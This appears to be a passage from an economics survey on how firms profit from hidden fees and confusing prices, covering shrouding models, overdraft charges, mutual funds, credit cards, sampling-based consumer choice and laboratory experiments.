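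The model has to cap the fee, since naive buyers would otherwise pay any amount. If eight guests in ten are naive, lowering the cap to $15 raises the room rate to $88. Naive guests then pay $103, which is $1 less than before, while sophisticated guests bear $98, which is $4 more. Across all ten guests, the gains and losses cancel out. Lowering the cap to $12 raises the threshold to 0.83, above the naive share of 0.8, so the hotels reveal their fees.

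Buyers who pay a fee again and again will eventually notice it. Suppose that a bank customer faces the same $20 fee every month for a year, or $10 of trouble each time to avoid it, and that a naive customer pays eight times before catching on. Shrouding then requires α to exceed

(10/20) × (12/8) = 0.75,

instead of 0.5. If she catches on after three payments the threshold is 2, which no share of naive customers can reach. With Sumit Agarwal and John Driscoll, Gabaix and Laibson found that bank customers do pay less in such fees the longer they have held their accounts. They expect any particular hidden fee to have a life cycle, starting high and obscure and becoming cheaper and better known. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees, so they do not expect shrouding as a whole to disappear.

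They also assume that a guest who hears about one hotel's fees will suspect other hotels of charging them too. But she may associate the fees only with the hotel that disclosed them, in which case disclosure makes that hotel look expensive.

The same market can have both a deceptive and an honest equilibrium. Suppose eight guests in ten are naive and an advertisement would teach half of them. If every hotel hides its fees, none gains by revealing them. But if every hotel reveals them, only four guests in ten are still naive, which is below the threshold, and no hotel can gain by going back to a $20 fee. Sarver shows that both equilibria are possible whenever α is above e/p̄ and (1 − λ)α is below it. If advertisements teach only a quarter of naive guests, six in ten remain naive, and even a small cost of advertising rules out the honest equilibrium. Where both equilibria exist, hotels may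 hide their fees only because the market started out that way, and a rule requiring every hotel to disclose at once could have a lasting effect that no single hotel could achieve.

### Ellison's customers, who know about the extras

Fees on extras can be high even when buyers are not naive. *A Model of Add-on Pricing* (Ellison, 2005) assumes that everyone understands that unadvertised extras are expensive. Ellison points out that most people know this about minibars, but someone choosing a hotel would not notice if one of them cut the price of a minibar Coke from $3 to $2, so no hotel gains customers by doing so. He wanted to know whether competition over room rates returns the minibar profits to guests.

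In Gabaix and Laibson's model, competition returns the profit from extras to customers through lower room rates, but in Ellison's it may not. Ellison's model has two kinds of customer. Some buy the extras and don't shop around much, while the others, whom he calls "cheapskates", refuse the extras and will switch hotels to save a dollar. A lower room rate therefore attracts mainly cheapskates.

Suppose a hotel has 100 guests. It breaks even on the rooms and makes a $30 profit on each of the 50 guests who buy extras. Cutting the room rate by $1 costs it $100 on its existing guests and attracts ten new ones. If half of the newcomers bought extras, they would bring in $140 and the cut would raise profit. If only two of the ten buy extras, they bring in $50, and the hotel is better off leaving its price alone. This is adverse selection again, but here the uncertainty is about the quality of the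 customers. All the hotels face the same problem, so room rates stay higher than they otherwise would and the hotels keep some of the profit from extras.

If the two kinds of customer are similar enough, they all buy the extras and this effect disappears. Ellison compares that case to a rule that lets every firm charge exactly $17 more than the price it announced, which would not change what people end up paying.

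Ellison's model does not explain why firms hide prices that they could advertise for free. He proves that when advertising costs nothing, one firm can gain by advertising a slightly lower price for the extra and taking its rival's best customers. The same tactic fails in Gabaix and Laibson's model because newly educated guests stop buying the extra, while Ellison's big spenders want it and will switch firms to get it for less.

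Ellison offered several possible reasons why firms hide fees, including advertising costs, tacit agreement among firms, and travel websites that let people search only for the base price. He also suggested that some customers are unsophisticated, an idea that Gabaix and Laibson developed. Ellison imagined Hertz advertising a $97 weekly car rental in Florida and adding that full insurance was available at a small discount from the usual $244. Some readers would check their own car insurance and find that they didn't need Hertz's, and others would decide not to rent a car at all.

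The two models also differ on who would benefit if the law made sellers include the extra in the headline price. In Ellison's model all customers would benefit, because those who buy extras would pay less and the cheapskates would get a better product that was worth the higher price to them. In the hotel example with eight naive guests in ten, the sophisticated guests would pay $100 like everyone else, instead of $94.

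### Overdraft charges in Britain

A fee can also catch people who could have looked it up. British banks published their charges for unauthorised overdrafts, and customers could find them in a few clicks. *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2012) adapts Gabaix and Laibson's model to such charges by removing the decision to shroud. Its naive customers do not expect to go overdrawn, so they ignore the charge however prominently the bank displays it.

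Suppose that a careless customer goes overdrawn τ times on average, that each time costs the bank c, and that being careful enough never to go overdrawn costs the customer e. A bank that charges the maximum p̄ makes τ(p̄ − c) on each naive customer and nothing on the careful ones. If it lowers the charge until being careful is no longer worth the effort, it makes e − τc on everyone. With α again as the naive share, banks charge the maximum when

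α > (e − τc) / (τ(p̄ − c)).

If τ is 1 and c is 0, this is the same threshold as before, e/p̄, even though no bank is hiding anything. A disclosure rule will do little for a customer who reads the charge and assumes it is meant for other people.

Armstrong and Vickers drew on figures for 2006 from the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator. Banks charged an average of about £23 for each payment they allowed from an account without enough money in it. These charges made up more than 30 percent of their revenue from current accounts, yet more than three quarters of accounts incurred none during the year. About 1.4 million people paid over £500. Customers who stayed in credit paid no account fee, an arrangement the banks called "free if in credit". Vickers (2021), in *Competition for Imperfect Consumers*, counts 42 million customers who rarely or never paid the charges and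 12 million who regularly did. Armstrong and Vickers thought it plausible that those who paid were poorer on average, but they had little direct evidence.

The survey answers suggest that many of these customers were naive in the model's sense. About a quarter of those who had paid a charge said they had not known it existed. Only 24 percent said they had overspent or had knowingly made a payment they couldn't put off, while the rest described an oversight, such as forgetting a bill. In an internal document, one bank predicted that raising these charges would harm its marketing less than changing its interest rates would, "due to its lower visibility". Two thirds of all customers did not know what their bank charged, but this is weaker evidence because most of them never paid the charge.

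High charges alone would not show that any customers were naive. Armstrong and Vickers also consider customers who are fully rational but find the small print tedious. If nobody reads it, every bank charges the maximum, and customers expect this and take care not to go overdrawn. That market is wasteful, but nobody in it holds a false belief. Nobody pays the charge either, whereas millions of people in Britain did.

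In the basic version of Armstrong and Vickers's model, the banks, like the hotels, make no profit because competition makes them pass all their overdraft revenue on to customers through cheaper accounts. But if accounts are already free and banks cannot pay people to open them, the banks keep whatever overdraft revenue is left after covering their costs.

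## Why inferior products can be the most profitable to sell deceptively

British banks with free accounts kept some of their overdraft revenue because they had no way to return it to customers. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka built a general model around that obstacle in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (2017). Sellers in the model offer identical products and compete on price, yet still profit from hidden fees. Their profits are safest when the product is worth less to buyers than it costs to supply, or is a worse deal than another available product.

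### A floor under the headline price

Suppose that several sellers offer the same product, which costs c to supply. Each sets a headline price and a hidden fee of up to ā. Every customer has to pay the fee, whereas Gabaix and Laibson's hotel guests could avoid theirs. Assume for now that all buyers are naive and that any seller can reveal every seller's fee to all buyers for free. The new element is a floor, f, on the headline price.

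Suppose a product costs sellers $10 to supply and the hidden fee can be at most $9. If there is no floor on the headline price, sellers undercut each other until it reaches $1, which returns the whole fee to buyers, as happened with the hotel's compulsory charge. *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, by Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, calls this the "safety-in-markets" argument. But if the headline price has a floor of $8, the undercutting stops there, buyers pay $17 in total, and sellers keep $7 on each sale.

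One reason for a price floor is that very low prices attract people who don't want the product. Suppose a bank account costs $30 to run and a naive customer pays $200 in hidden fees. A bank that gives $100 to anyone who opens an account makes $70 on each naive customer and loses $130 on each person who takes the cash and never uses the account. It loses money overall if more than 35% of new customers do that. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2012), in *The Market for Deceptive Products*, cite a finding that a German bank earned €2,560 a year per customer from securities transactions, and point out that many people would open an account just to collect a payment of that size.

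The law can also impose a price floor, as it does for American mutual funds, and some countries forbid supermarkets to sell below the wholesale price. Buyers' suspicion may have the same effect, since sellers will not set a price so low that people think there must be a catch. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018) note in *Behavioral Industrial Organization* that, perversely, sellers can keep profits from wary buyers that they would have passed on to completely unsuspecting buyers as lower prices.

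A price floor matters only if prices fall far enough to reach it. Hotel rooms are expensive to supply and the extras bring in a limited amount, so competition can return all of that money to customers through lower room rates without bringing those rates close to zero. Prices are more likely to reach the floor for bank accounts and credit cards, which cost little to supply compared with the fees they can earn.

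### When it pays to reveal the fee

Let v be what the product is worth to a buyer, u the benefit she would get from not buying it, and s the seller's share of customers. A seller keeps the fee hidden if

s(f + ā − c) ≥ v − u − c.

The left side is the seller's profit from keeping the fees hidden, when it serves its usual share of customers and each pays the floor price plus the maximum fee. The right side is the most it could earn by revealing the fees. It would then win every customer in the market, but an informed buyer will pay no more than v − u in total. If this shrouding condition holds for every seller, there is a deceptive equilibrium.

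In the example, with u at zero and a product worth $12, a seller that exposes the $17 total and charges $16.99 will attract nobody, because its advertisement shows buyers that its own product is a bad deal too. To sell anything, it must cut its total price to $12, which leaves a profit of $2 on each buyer, whereas it earns $7 on each of its own customers if it stays quiet. The table assumes that sellers share the market equally and gives profits per buyer in the whole market.

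| Sellers | Profit from hiding the fee | Profit from revealing it if the product is worth $12 | Profit from revealing it if the product is worth $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.50 | $2, so both hide it | −$1, so both hide it |
| 3 | $2.33 | $2, so all hide it | −$1, so all hide it |
| 4 | $1.75 | $2, so hiding breaks down | −$1, so all hide it |
| 10 | $0.70 | $2, so hiding breaks down | −$1, so all hide it |

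With a product worth $12, a fourth seller is enough to end the deception. Each seller's share is then so small that it would rather disclose its fees and take the whole market at an honest price. Once the fees are disclosed, competition pushes the total price down to $10. Adding competitors therefore lowers the price, as the optimistic argument predicts, but only when the fourth seller enters. Going from two sellers to three does not lower it.

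If a product is worth $9 to buyers but costs more than that to supply, a seller that tells the truth cannot sell it at a profit. The deception therefore survives with any number of sellers, and each buyer pays $17 for something worth $9.

If the product were worth $18, deception would fail even with two sellers. Buyers who learned the total price was $17 would still want it, and an honest seller could win them all by charging $16.99. Profitable deception in this model therefore always leaves buyers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

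Sophisticated buyers make deception harder to sustain only when the product is worth more than it costs to make. In this model they see the fee but cannot avoid it, so they don't buy while the total is $17. A seller that reveals the fee and cuts its price to $12 wins them as well as the naive buyers. If one buyer in five is sophisticated, three sellers earn only $1.87 each per buyer from hiding the fee, less than the $2 one of them could earn by revealing it. The maximum number of sellers that can sustain deception therefore falls from three to two. When the product is worth $9, sophisticated buyers never want it at a price that covers its cost, so their presence doesn't make revealing the fee more profitable.

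In their 2012 paper, Heidhues and colleagues give a type of American mortgage as a possible example of a wasteful product. For an initial period, borrowers could pay less than the interest due, so their debt grew and their monthly payments could later double or more. In 2005 these loans were 19 percent of new lending by Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender. Countrywide reportedly made a gross profit of 4 percent on them, compared with 2 percent on traditional government-backed loans. The loans suited some people, such as those who could count on a sharp rise in income, so the example holds only if Heidhues and colleagues are right that they did not suit most borrowers.

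### How a better product protects a worse one

Now suppose that ten sellers offer the product worth $12, too many for the deception to last. Buyers pay $10 and gain $2 each. Then a better product enters the market. It also costs $10 to supply but is worth $13. It has no hidden fee, and competition sets its price at $10.

The older product can stay on the market if sellers hide its fee and charge the floor price of $8. Naive buyers then choose it because they think they will gain $4, compared with $3 from the new product. Sophisticated buyers know that its full price is $17 and choose the new one. If a seller exposed the fee, naive buyers would also switch to the new product unless the seller offered them a gain of at least $3. That would mean a total price of at most $9 for a product that costs the seller $10, so no seller exposes the fee, however many sellers there are. The better product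 makes sophisticated buyers $1 better off than before, while naive buyers go from gaining $2 to losing $5.

Sellers of the better product do not expose the deception either, because competition has reduced their profit per customer to zero, so they would gain nothing from new customers. All the profit in the market comes from the worse product. Sellers therefore have a reason to advertise it or pay intermediaries to recommend it, and that spending can use up the profit.

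If the product with the hidden fee were clearly better than the honest alternative and had many sellers, a seller with a small market share would gain by revealing the fee and selling the product to everyone at a lower price. Heidhues and colleagues therefore conclude that a product with hidden fees must be inferior if many firms sell it profitably alongside a cheap, honest alternative.

### Whether sellers would settle on silence

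An honest equilibrium always exists alongside the deceptive one, since a seller loses nothing by revealing fees that a rival has already revealed. The predictions above assume that sellers end up in the deceptive equilibrium whenever there is one.

Heidhues and colleagues defend this choice by supposing that revealing the fees costs a seller something. If sellers were sure that someone would reveal the fees, they would compete on the total price, profits would fall to zero, and the seller that revealed the fees could not recover the cost. They prove that any such cost, however small, makes the deceptive equilibrium the only one, and every seller also prefers it.

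The proof assumes that one seller can educate the whole market. In a 2014 model by Wenzel that Heidhues and Kőszegi describe, more buyers learn about the fee as more sellers mention it, which seems realistic if people ignore a warning until they have heard it several times. Having more sellers then makes both the honest and the deceptive equilibrium easier to sustain. Wenzel argues that sellers in a crowded market will tend towards honesty, because hiding a fee is risky when it depends on every rival staying quiet. That model has no price floor and builds on Gabaix and Laibson's, so it doesn't refute the result, but it shows that the outcome depends heavily on how buyers learn. Heidhues and Kőszegi call research on what kinds of communication buyers find credible "virtually non-existent".

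### Why sellers invent new fees and share them

In the models so far, the hidden fee already exists, but someone has to invent it first. In *Exploitative Innovation*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2016) examine when inventing a new way to charge naive buyers is profitable, and compare this with the profit from improving the product.

Without a binding floor on the headline price, a seller that invents a new hidden fee profits only from the part that rivals cannot copy. Suppose that a product costs $100 and every seller can collect $50 in hidden fees. One seller then invents a way to collect another $20, and its rivals copy half of it. The rivals now break even at a headline price of $40. The inventor charges just under $40, wins the whole market and collects $70 in fees, for a profit of almost $10 per customer. It would earn nothing if rivals could copy the full $20.

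When the price floor binds, a seller can profit from a fee that everyone copies, because the extra revenue no longer lowers headline prices. The seller may even want its competitors to copy the fee. For example, the four sellers of the $12 product could not sustain the deception with a fee of $9. If one of them invents a way to raise the fee to $11 and all four adopt it, each earns $2.25 per buyer in the market by hiding the fee, more than the $2 from telling the truth, so the deception holds. If the inventor kept the idea to itself, the other three would still earn only $1.75 by hiding their fees, and one of them would expose everyone's fees.

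Improving the product can have the opposite effect. With three sellers, hiding the $9 fee earns each of them $2.33. If one seller finds an improvement that makes the product worth $13 and the others copy it, revealing the fees becomes worth $3 to a seller, more than hiding them earns. A seller then reveals them and all the profits vanish, so the seller that found the improvement would have paid to keep it off the market.

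Improvements that rivals cannot copy are most valuable to a seller when the product costs more than it is worth. If ten firms sell the $9 product and one makes its version worth $9.50, that firm can charge a headline price of $8.50 and attract every naive buyer. Its profit rises from $0.70 to $7.50 per buyer in the market. Its rivals cannot win those buyers back by disclosing the full price, because their product still costs more than it is worth.

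As evidence, Heidhues and colleagues cite teaser rates and complicated repayment schedules, which financial firms introduced even though competitors could easily copy them and quickly did. Many card issuers also send account data to Argus, an information service that tells them how other issuers charge fees and build up customers' balances. Hotels could surely invent more charges for cancellations and changes but seem less interested in doing so, which fits a market with no binding price floor. The comparison is suggestive at best, and the paper allows for other explanations.

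The floor also changes the effect of limiting a fee. In the hotel example, a lower limit on the fee raised the room rate. Here, if a regulator lowers the maximum fee from $9 to $7 for ten sellers of the $9 product, the headline price stays at $8 and buyers save the full $2. The 2009 US credit card law provided a real test. But limiting existing fees also increases the reward for inventing a fee that the regulator has not thought of.

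### Mutual funds

A mutual fund pools investors' money. The managers of an active fund choose its investments, while a passive fund copies a market index at low cost. Heidhues and colleagues treat the entry charge, which investors pay when they buy, as the headline price and the yearly management fee as the hidden one. They set the floor on the entry charge at zero because they read the Investment Company Act of 1940 as forbidding funds to favor new investors over existing ones, and they know of no fund that offers new investors cash or discounts.

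Several studies they cite suggest that investors overlook management fees. In a 1998 survey of 2,000 fund investors, only 18.9 percent could give any estimate of their largest fund's expenses. As with the printer owners, this shows ignorance but not necessarily naivety. A 2005 study by Barber, Odean and Zheng is stronger evidence because it tracked where investors put their money. They put less into funds with high entry charges, but the study found no relationship between a fund's operating expenses and the flow of money.

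If active funds are inferior and profitable, new ones should keep appearing. Their number rose from 426 in 1975, just before low-cost index funds arrived, to 7,223 in 2012. In 2026, the trade publication ETF Trends reported a record wave of new active exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade on a stock market.

Whether active funds are inferior depends on the kind of fund. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) compares active funds, after fees, with passive funds that people could have bought. Over the ten years to June 2026, 25 percent of active funds survived and beat the average passive fund in their category. The share was 13 percent for funds that buy large US companies and 45 percent for bond funds. Cheaper funds succeeded more often, at 33 percent for the cheapest fifth and 20 percent for the most expensive fifth. Results over short periods vary considerably. Ganti,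 Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, found that 67 percent of active funds in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of the year, down from 79 percent in 2025. Their employer, S&P Dow Jones Indices, has a commercial interest in index investing.

Other findings fit the theory less well. Morningstar also reports that the average dollar in active funds did better than the average active fund in 16 of 20 categories, and infers that investors favor cheaper and better funds, which they would not do if they ignored management fees altogether. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard*, the stock accounts of large institutions, which one would expect to read the fees, lag behind the index about as often as mutual funds do, whether or not fees are deducted. This suggests that many investors overestimate what managers can achieve, a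 mistake about value instead of price. The model can accommodate that mistake, because overvaluing the worse product makes buyers even more likely to choose it, but hidden fees are then only part of the explanation.

The best-known objection is that Vanguard, a fund company, has spent decades telling investors about the advantages of cheap passive funds, which no seller in the basic model has a reason to do. Heidhues and colleagues reply that a seller will educate buyers if it has some advantage in the better product and little stake in the worse one. Suppose one of the ten sellers in the two-product example can make the better product for $9.50 when everyone else needs $10. Educating naive buyers would earn it 50 cents on each of them but cost it the 70 cents it makes from deception, so it doesn't. If it sold none of the worse product, it would educate them as long as reaching each buyer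 cost less than 50 cents. Heidhues and colleagues argue that Vanguard has only a weak reason to educate investors because its margins are thin. In 1999 it managed $442 billion and spent $8 million on advertising, about as much as a fund company a hundredth of its size.

That explains Vanguard's small advertising budget better than it explains the growth of index funds since then. In 2012 index funds held about 10 percent of US mutual fund assets. By 2026, according to ETF Trends, passive funds held most fund assets, although its figure may cover a wider range of funds. The model has a single round of sales in which buyers learn either everything or nothing, so it cannot represent investors gradually changing their minds over decades.

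### Credit cards

For credit cards, the hidden fee is mostly interest. In Heidhues and colleagues' version, a naive customer takes a card for convenience and expects to pay off the balance on time, but delays paying when the bill arrives. The headline price is the annual fee, which is zero for most popular American cards. Because people can hold several cards, the fee does not fall below zero. Someone who takes a new card for a $50 gift may keep using her old one, in which case the issuer has paid $50 for a customer who brings in no interest.

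Ausubel's 1991 study of the credit card industry supports the claim that these profits survive competition. Banks that bought card balances from each other paid an average of 20 percent more than the amount owed, so they evidently expected to earn a lot from those customers. Card interest rates also stayed high when the banks' own borrowing costs changed. The 2012 paper reports that issuers mailed 5 billion offers in 2000, almost four a month for every US household. One would expect firms to compete this way if they could not cut the headline price any further. These figures are all about a generation old.

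Reward cards seem to contradict the price floor, since cash back and airline miles amount to a negative price. Heidhues and colleagues answer that customers earn rewards only by using the card, so people who take a card and never use it get nothing. Generous rewards would still attract people who collect them and always pay on time, which limits how generous issuers can be. The answer is reasonable, but it means that competition returns some of the interest to cardholders, including those who never pay any.

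The claim that the issuers' silence shows credit cards to be a bad product for many of their users is harder to accept. The reasoning is that, with thousands of issuers, one of them would have explained the true cost of borrowing if informed customers still wanted the card. The conclusion has some independent support, since Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman estimated in 2007 that having a credit card harms the average household headed by someone with a high school degree but no college degree as much as losing $2,000 at age 20 would. But the inference from silence holds only if educating customers is cheap and effective. Heidhues and colleagues call their own assumption about this "unrealistically extreme" and note that making education harder only makes deception more likely. It also makes silence less informative, because an issuer that cannot convince people they will borrow more than they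 plan to has no reason to try, even if its card is worth having.

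## Why more sellers can mean more confusing offers

Hidden fees work because some buyers do not expect them. Sellers can also profit from buyers who expect every charge but cannot work out which offer costs less in total. A buyer comparing two phone contracts may know that each has a monthly fee, a connection charge, a price per minute and a penalty for leaving early, and still pick the more expensive one. Obfuscation, or making offers needlessly hard to compare, can happen even when every price is disclosed. It does not require an intention to mislead, and Fehr and Wu (2025) point out in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets* that it may be a by-product of the pursuit of profit.

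Obfuscation does not always deceive. A buyer who gives up comparing and picks at random, knowing that she may overpay, is confused but not deceived. But if she checks one price and assumes it is typical of the seller's prices, she may well be mistaken, and a seller can set its prices to exploit that mistake.

### Choosing a bank by a single fee

*Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler 2005, published 2006) models buyers who make this mistake. Its main example is banks that offer many services and charge a separate fee for each. Customers don't know which services they will need, and the full list of fees is too long to evaluate. So each customer picks one service at random, checks what every bank charges for it and joins the cheapest. She is then subject to all of that bank's fees.

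Suppose every service is worth $10 to customers and costs nothing to supply. One bank charges $4 for everything. Its rival gives away half of its services and charges $10 for the rest, an average of $5. Customers who happen to check a free service join the rival, and the others join the $4 bank, so each bank gets half the market. The rival is the worse choice for customers, but it earns an average of $5 per service while the other bank earns $4.

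Three more banks enter, all charging a flat $4. Half the market checks one of the free services at the bank with uneven fees, and that bank still attracts all of those customers. The four flat-fee banks share the other half. They can undercut each other, but no flat fee above zero will attract a customer who has seen a free service elsewhere. Once the flat fee is below $3.75, a bank earns more by copying the uneven fees than by undercutting again.

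Spiegler proved that there is only one equilibrium in which all banks follow the same strategy. With these numbers, it looks like this:

| Number of banks | Services given away | Fees for the rest | Average fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost none | spread evenly from $0 to $10 | $5 |
| 3 | 38% | $4.27 to $10 | $5 |
| 6 | 49% | about $9 to $10 | $5 |
| Very many | 50% | $10 | $5 |

Adding more banks makes the fees more uneven but doesn't lower the average. If each bank had to charge one fee for all its services, customers could learn that fee by checking one service, and competition would push it to zero.

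The average stays at $5 because free services attract customers and expensive ones bring in the money. Let a be the share of services that a bank gives away, with the rest priced at $10, and let h be the chance that a customer who sees a free service there joins that bank. The bank's profit per service, averaged over all customers in the market, is

10(1 − a) × a × h.

New rivals reduce h, because more of them will give away the service that the customer checks. But a(1 − a) is largest when a is one half, whatever the value of h. Spiegler shows that in equilibrium this simple plan earns the same as the more varied fees in the table, so those fees have the same average.

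A good alternative outside the market doesn't help these customers either. Suppose they know that their current arrangement gives them $7 of value per service. With three or more banks, each bank responds by giving away half of its services and charging $10 for the rest. A customer leaves her old arrangement if any bank charges nothing for the service she checks, which happens 87.5 percent of the time with three banks and 99.9 percent with ten. Those who switch get an average of $5 of value per service instead of $7, so they would be better off if they could not enter the market.

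When banks also choose the quality of each service, adding enough banks to the market leads them to spend too much on the services they give away. Since their profits don't change, customers bear the entire cost.

These results depend on how little customers check. Someone who knows which service she will use can compare its price, and banks then compete for her in the ordinary way. They also compete hard on anything that every customer looks at, such as the main interest rate. Larger samples help too. Spiegler works out a special case with many banks and an outside alternative that gives customers the full value of every service. Banks there keep 1/(K + 1) of the value when customers check K services at each bank, so checking nine services instead of one reduces the banks' share from a half to a tenth. (An AI system that could read the whole list of fees would take this further.)

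### Healers who cure nobody

Sampling can even create demand for a product that does nothing. *The market for quacks* (Spiegler, 2006) models patients who choose treatments based on anecdotes, although no treatment changes their chance of recovering.

Suppose half of all patients recover whether or not they are treated. Each patient hears one story about a client of each quack and one about someone who went untreated. If the untreated person stayed ill and a quack's client got better, that quack's treatment seems to work. A quarter of patients hear this combination of stories when there is one quack, and 44 percent hear it about at least one quack when there are three. More quacks therefore convince more patients, but they also make it more likely that a patient hears of two successes and picks the cheaper quack. Spiegler found that patients' losses do not consistently rise or fall as the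 number of quacks grows.

The quacks can weaken this price competition by offering treatments that are as different as possible. Spiegler's (2017) lecture slides, *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, illustrate this with forecasters who guess the winners of horse races. Each race has ten equally matched horses. A customer remembers one past race and hires the cheapest forecaster who picked its winner, unless her own guess was also right.

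Five forecasters name five different horses in each race, so half the time one of them got the remembered race right. The customer's own guess was wrong in nine out of ten of those cases. She therefore hires a forecaster 45 percent of the time, paying the full value of a correct prediction for a guess. With ten forecasters, she hires one 90 percent of the time. With twenty, each horse can be named by at least two forecasters, and competition between them pushes the price to zero. In this example, adding forecasters makes customers worse off before competition eventually protects them.

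Spiegler concluded from the quacks model that the interventions that normally drive out low-quality firms may not help as long as patients reason from anecdotes.

### Complicated prices and easy searches

Sellers can also profit from obfuscation when buyers know they are confused. In *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009), firms sell identical products, and complicated prices keep some buyers from learning which firm is cheapest. Prices stay above cost and may even rise as more firms enter.

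To see how entry could have this effect, suppose a market has 60 informed buyers, who find the cheapest seller, and 40 uninformed buyers, who choose at random. A seller with a mid-range price has an even chance of undercutting a single rival, so it can expect 30 informed buyers and 20 uninformed ones. Against nine rivals, its chance of being cheapest is about 1 in 500, so it can expect four uninformed buyers and almost no informed ones. It therefore has much more to gain from keeping buyers uninformed. Other assumptions lead to the opposite result. *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication* (Carlin and Manso, 2009) lets investors learn over time and finds that obfuscation decreases with competition.

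In *Deception and Competition in Search Markets*, Gamp and Krähmer (2018) consider what happens when searching gets easier. In their model, sophisticated buyers can judge a product's quality when they visit a seller, but naive buyers see only the price. Honest sellers offer a good product to everyone, while deceptive sellers offer an inferior one that costs less to make and fools only naive buyers.

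Suppose a good product costs $80 to make, an inferior one costs $50, and three buyers in ten are naive. Both kinds of seller must charge about the same price. At $100, an honest seller with 100 visitors earns $20 from each, or $2,000, while a deceptive seller sells only to the 30 naive visitors and earns $50 from each, or $1,500. If easier searching pushes the price down to $85, the honest seller earns $500 and the deceptive one $1,050. Gamp and Krähmer prove that as the cost of searching approaches zero, honest sellers disappear, even if only a small share of buyers are naive. When searching still has a noticeable cost, making it easier can either increase or reduce deception.

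In the hotel model, sophisticated guests gained from the presence of naive ones. Here they lose, because they waste time inspecting inferior products.

The weak point of this result is that an honest seller could profit by educating the whole market. Gamp and Krähmer acknowledge that such a seller would take all of the deceptive sellers' customers. In their model, honest sellers stay quiet only if they can educate just the customers already in their shop, who might then look elsewhere.

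### Computer memory on Pricewatch

The price comparison site Pricewatch made searching very easy, and its retailers responded with obfuscation. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied computer memory listed on the site from May 2000 to May 2001. They recorded prices hourly and got sales and cost figures from a firm that ran two of the competing websites.

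Dozens of small retailers competed on Pricewatch, which at first ranked offers by item price alone. Some retailers therefore listed a memory module for $1 and added $40 for shipping at checkout. Pricewatch then required retailers to offer ground shipping for no more than $11. One retailer responded by warning that orders shipped this way had low priority and might take two weeks to arrive. Others sold the advertised module with no warranty and a 20 percent charge for returns, or sent buyers to a page with expensive upgrades already selected.

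Buyers were very sensitive to the listed price. For one common type of module, Ellison and Ellison estimated that a 1 percent price increase cut a website's sales of the cheapest version by about 25 percent. Falling from first to seventh place on the list cut those sales by 83 percent and sales of the medium-quality version by 66 percent, even though the list did not rank the medium-quality version. Buyers evidently used the list to choose a few websites and then looked for better products only on those sites.

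With buyers this sensitive, a simple pricing rule implies a margin of 3 to 6 percent, but the firm's average was about 12 percent. Part of the difference fits Ellison's earlier model, in which a price cut mainly attracts people who won't buy upgrades. When one of the firm's sites was first on a list for larger modules, 63 percent of the modules it sold were the cheapest version, compared with 35 percent when it was tenth. Selection of this kind raises margins even when buyers foresee every price, so the extra margin does not measure deception. The cost and sales data also come from only one firm.

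### Adding sellers in the laboratory

Experiments can separate confusion from real differences between products. In Kalayci and Potters's *Buyer confusion and market prices* (2011), two sellers chose their prices and how many attributes their products had. Extra attributes cost the sellers nothing and added no value to the product, but made it harder to evaluate. When products had more attributes, buyers made more mistakes and prices were higher. Prices and profits were also higher than in markets where the buyers were computer programs that never made a mistake. However, another early experiment, *Does product complexity matter for competition in experimental retail markets?* (2011), found no significant effect of complexity on prices.

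Kalayci (2011), in *Essays in Behavioral Industrial Organization*, compared markets with two and three sellers. Adding a third seller did not change how complicated sellers made their offers, but prices fell and buyers were better off.

*Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett, 2024) reports a larger test, with 192 participants, for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The product was worth 800 tokens to buyers and cost sellers 100. In some markets sellers posted a single price, and in others they split it into 16 parts that buyers had to add up.

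| Market | Average price paid | Buyers' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, single price | 206 tokens | 5.6% |
| Two sellers, 16 parts | 348 tokens | 14.4% |
| Four sellers, single price | 126 tokens | 14.6% |
| Four sellers, 16 parts | 165 tokens | 27.8% |

With prices in 16 parts, doubling the number of sellers from two to four roughly doubled the mistakes but also cut the average price by more than half. Some of the extra mistakes are to be expected, because the best of four offers is easier to miss than the best of two. With four sellers, splitting the price still cost buyers an average of 38 tokens. These experiments don't support the prediction that entry raises prices, at least for two to four sellers, but they show that obfuscation can persist when more sellers enter.

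An earlier two-seller experiment in the same report suggests why prices stayed above cost. In a model fitted to its data, a seller facing a low-priced rival could often earn more by charging a higher price in a complicated form than by undercutting.

### When buyers avoid complicated offers

Obfuscation would stop being profitable if buyers refused to consider offers that they could not easily compare. Gaudeul and Sugden (2009), in *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods*, argue that people often do consider only the options that are easiest to compare. A seller with an unusual tariff then loses customers before they look at its price, so sellers have a reason to adopt a common standard.

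Fehr and Wu tested this in an experiment in which six sellers and ten buyers traded imaginary phones for 20 rounds. Sellers could add up to six extra features, each with its own value and price. Buyers had to click to reveal the features one at a time and paid a small charge for every second they looked. In a comparison market, where the computer displayed each offer's overall value, prices fell to cost within a few rounds.

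When the extra features added no value, offers became simple over time in half of the markets, and buyers there got almost all the gains from trade. They had noticed that complicated phones tended to be worse deals, and avoided them even when a simpler phone had the same total value and price. In the other half, offers stayed complicated and sellers kept much of the gain.

When the features were worth more than they cost, buyers had little reason to avoid complexity, because phones with more features were usually better. Sellers put the worst features last, where fewer buyers would see them, and kept about a third of the gains from trade even in the later rounds. This result is the more worrying one for real markets, because extra features there are often useful. But buyers could not recognize a seller from one round to the next, so sellers had no reputation to lose.

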